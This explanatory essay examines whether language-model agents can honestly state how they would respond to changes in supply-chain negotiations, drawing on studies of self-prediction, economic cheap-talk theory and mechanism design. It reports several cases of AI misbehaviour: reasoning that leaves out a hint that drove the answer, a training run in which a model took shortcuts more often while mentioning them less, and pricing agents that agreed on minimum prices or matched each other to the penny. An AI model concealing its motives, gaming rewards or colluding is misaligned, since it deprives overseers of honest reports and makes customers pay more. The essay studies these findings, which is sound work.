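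*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education. The researchers collected each model's decision on every possible combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew its whole response rule. They then asked the model to change a case so that its own decision would flip, and gave it the changed case in a fresh conversation to see whether it did.

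| Request | Changes that reversed the decision (income task) | Changes that were the smallest possible (average of all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that would reverse the decision | 97% | 3% |
| The smallest such change | 36% | 15% |

When models could change as much as they liked to reverse their own decisions, they usually changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house allowed. A retailer that says it would cancel its order if the price tripled is also being truthful, but that doesn't help a supplier considering an 8% rise. When asked for the smallest change, models usually changed too little to reverse the decision, like a retailer that threatens to cancel over a 2% rise and then doesn't.

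Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures of the strongest models, because o3 could always tell which of four cases was closest to the original. Unstable decisions do not explain these failures either, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times, 91% of one model's unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. Telling another model to predict its own decisions step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

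Newer models still make such mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes an arithmetic problem to which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

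A model that rarely changes its answers will usually be right if it always predicts that it won't. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave credit only for predictions that beat a simple guess based on the model's usual behaviour. By that standard, the models they tested had some skill but fell well short of perfect, and more capable models were not consistently better.

### Knowledge of models in general

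Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, then measured how often they did. Across nine tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was almost zero, at 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, and to 0.28 when they saw the items but were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models seemed to rely on a general idea of how AI systems behave.

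If that is also true of ordering agents, a supplier's agent that knew a retailer's situation could guess how the retailer's agent would respond about as well as the retailer's agent could. But the supplier's agent usually doesn't know the retailer's situation. A sensitivity may still be worth sending because the sender knows its own stock and contracts, even if it has no special insight into its own reasoning.

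Training can improve these predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts they had not trained on, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

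Researchers disagree about whether models have any advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found none, since a second model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well when both were trained on the same examples of it. Zeng and colleagues mostly agree, although they found an advantage in one pair of models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier research differently, arguing that models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts. But it notes that in one earlier study, models barely beat chance at predicting which of two equally suitable decision rules they would use. That task is the closest of those studied to stating a response rule.

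Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These free-form explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but misled strong models because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

Agents may not need self-knowledge if they can test how they would decide. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model sends an altered version of the question to a fresh copy of itself and sees what the copy decides. A retailer's agent could give ten copies the same records with demand 10% higher, and report the average order. This takes extra computing for every condition, and the copies may disagree, in which case the retailer should report the spread as well as the average. If the reported sensitivity were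 "15 more, give or take 20", the supplier would at least know not to rely on it.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A supplier that tries to work out a retailer's flexibility from the reasoning behind an order may get it wrong, because written reasoning can omit what drove the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which questions came with a hint at the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

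Measured rates of unfaithful reasoning are much lower without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for models that justify an answer after the fact, for example by answering "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. This test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently hides the same motive.

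Training can make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

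In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Still, a company that penalised its ordering agents for writing about hoarding might teach them to hoard without writing about it.

### Why an agent might exaggerate

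Chopra and colleagues leave strategic misreporting to later work. But a firm may exaggerate its needs, as customers do when they expect rationing, or understate its flexibility so that other firms adjust instead.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such messages can convey. Suppose a retailer will need between 100 and 200 units, with every amount equally likely, and only the retailer knows how many. The supplier wants to make exactly that number. The retailer wants 10 more, because the supplier pays for any leftovers. Each firm's loss grows with the square of the difference between the quantity made and the quantity it prefers.

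If the supplier believed every number it heard, a retailer that needed 140 units would ask for 150. A supplier that expected this would subtract 10, so the retailer would add 20, and soon the supplier could learn nothing from an exact number.

A vaguer message can remove the retailer's reason to lie. Suppose the retailer says "low" if it needs fewer than 130 units and "high" otherwise. The supplier then makes 115 or 165, the midpoint of the corresponding range. A retailer that needs exactly 130 would like to receive 140, which is 25 away from both amounts, so either message suits it equally well. A retailer that needs less does better by saying "low", and one that needs more does better by saying "high".

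The more the two firms' interests differ, the less the retailer can credibly say. In the table, the supplier's typical error is the square root of its average squared error.

| Extra units the retailer wants | Most messages it can use honestly | Supplier's typical error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

With only one message, the supplier learns nothing. The retailer's temptation to lie also hurts the retailer itself. When it wants 10 extra units, its average loss is 408 with the two vague messages, but would be 100 if it could commit to telling the truth. Both firms would therefore gain from a way to make honesty credible.

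### Inflated forecasts and partial trust

Firms do inflate their forecasts. Terwiesch, Ren, Ho and Cohen (2005) studied the forecasts that a buyer of semiconductor equipment gave its suppliers. The buyer sometimes forecast orders that it never placed. Suppliers responded to unreliable forecasts with worse delivery service, and the buyer gave more inflated forecasts to suppliers that had served it badly. Each side was punishing the other, which gave both new reasons to behave badly.

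People are nevertheless more honest than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment that Özer, Zheng and Chen published in 2011, one participant received a private forecast of demand and sent a report to a second, who decided how much capacity to build. The first participant always gained from extra capacity and paid nothing for it, so in theory the report should have been worthless, as in the last row of the table. But the first participants, though they inflated their reports, still sent higher ones when their forecasts were higher, and the second participants discounted the reports without ignoring them.

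This happened even when participants had no complex contracts and no chance to build a reputation. Özer, Zheng and Chen conclude that trust is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. For example, people cooperated more when capacity was cheap and believing an inflated report therefore cost less.

Language-model agents may not behave like these participants. In earlier experiments, some models withheld information even though they had nothing to gain, and others treated announced plans as talk without consequences. A supplier therefore cannot assume that an unfamiliar agent will be as honest as a typical laboratory participant.

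### Making the truth pay

A contract can remove the reason to exaggerate. If the retailer has to pay for any units it asked for but did not take, it no longer wants 10 extra. The two firms then want the same quantity, and the retailer can state its needs exactly. The contract also shifts risk to the retailer, which may ask for too little if its forecast is uncertain.

Reputation can work without a contract if the firms expect to deal with each other again and the supplier can later compare the forecast with the orders. A sensitivity is harder to judge this way, because if demand never rises by 10%, the supplier never finds out whether the retailer would have ordered 15 more. Reputation also fails if an agent can return under a new name.

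Another approach is to charge agents for the effects of what they report. In the example of the three firms choosing between Monday and Thursday deliveries, suppose each pair splits its shared cost equally. The retailer would pay $15 on Monday and $20 on Thursday ($5 plus $15 for extra staff). It prefers Monday, although Thursday would cut the group's total from $60 to $35. If the retailer claimed that the extra staff cost $45, the group would stay on Monday. The retailer would save $5, but the other two firms together would pay $30 more.

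The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea behind the remedy. An agent whose report changes the group's choice pays the extra cost that the change imposes on the others. The retailer would pay $30 for keeping the group on Monday, so lying would cost it $45 in total, compared with $20 for telling the truth. If the staff really cost $45, the retailer would still be honest, because staying on Monday would cost it $45 and moving to Thursday would cost it $50. With the original costs, honest firms move to Thursday and nobody pays a charge.

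The method needs someone outside the group to collect the charges, and two agents can sometimes cheat it by coordinating their lies. It also requires agents to put accurate numbers on their costs. A language model that misjudges its own preferences could report them honestly and still lead the group to the wrong choice.

### How visible rules can keep prices high

Accurate and honest messages can still harm people outside the group. Fish stocks recover when fishing companies each promise to catch less if the others do, but shops that make the same kind of promise not to cut prices leave their customers paying more.

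The economist Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that pricing algorithms can produce this result without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product. A hundred customers will each pay up to $20 and buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to almost $10.

Now suppose one seller installs a program that instantly matches the other's price, up to $20, and the other seller can read the program. If the second seller charges $11, each earns $50, but at $20 each earns $500. The second seller can't win extra customers by charging less, because the program matches its price before anyone can buy. It therefore raises its price to $20 purely out of self-interest.

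In Salcedo's model, firms end up with close to the profits of a monopoly in every equilibrium, within certain ranges of the model's parameters. If prices were low, either firm could install a program that rewards its rival for raising them, and wait for the rival to read it. The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Each firm is committed to its program for a while.
- The programs respond quickly to market conditions.
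- Rivals can work out how each other's programs behave.
- Firms can revise their own programs after learning about a rival's.

The third assumption holds when agents publish their response rules. The first is less certain for language-model agents, because their decisions can vary from run to run. An agent also may not honor a stated sensitivity, such as "I will match any price cut", unless something enforces it. New sellers who undercut both firms could also weaken the result.

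### Matching prices without seeing the rules

Agents can also collude when their rules are hidden. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which all sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

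Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched those prices to the penny. They could not see each other's programs or stated sensitivities, so visible response rules cannot be the only cause of collusion.

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because competition also pushes identical sellers toward a single price, though one close to cost. Anthropic classes the matching as collusion but doesn't give the price the agents settled on, so it is hard to tell how much customers would have lost. Amar cites two other groups who found that pricing agents can collude. Calvano and colleagues studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error, and Fish and colleagues studied language models.

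Clear rules may help. In Amar's supply-chain game, the instructions banned side payments and deals that hurt customers, and told agents that a facilitator recorded violations. Amar's keyword search found no proposed payments. But the four companies were one another's suppliers and customers, not rivals, and they could not transfer money in the game, so the result is poor evidence of how competing sellers would behave under the same ban.

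Whether sharing does harm also depends on who receives the information. A retailer helps its supplier plan by telling it how it would respond to higher demand, but telling a competing retailer how it would respond to a price cut discourages that competitor from cutting prices. These two kinds of sharing can be hard to separate when competing retailers use the same supplier. Chopra and colleagues designed sensitivities to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so one retailer's sensitivities could reach another through the supplier. The supplier could limit this by passing on only the total change in orders it expects, not how each retailer would respond.
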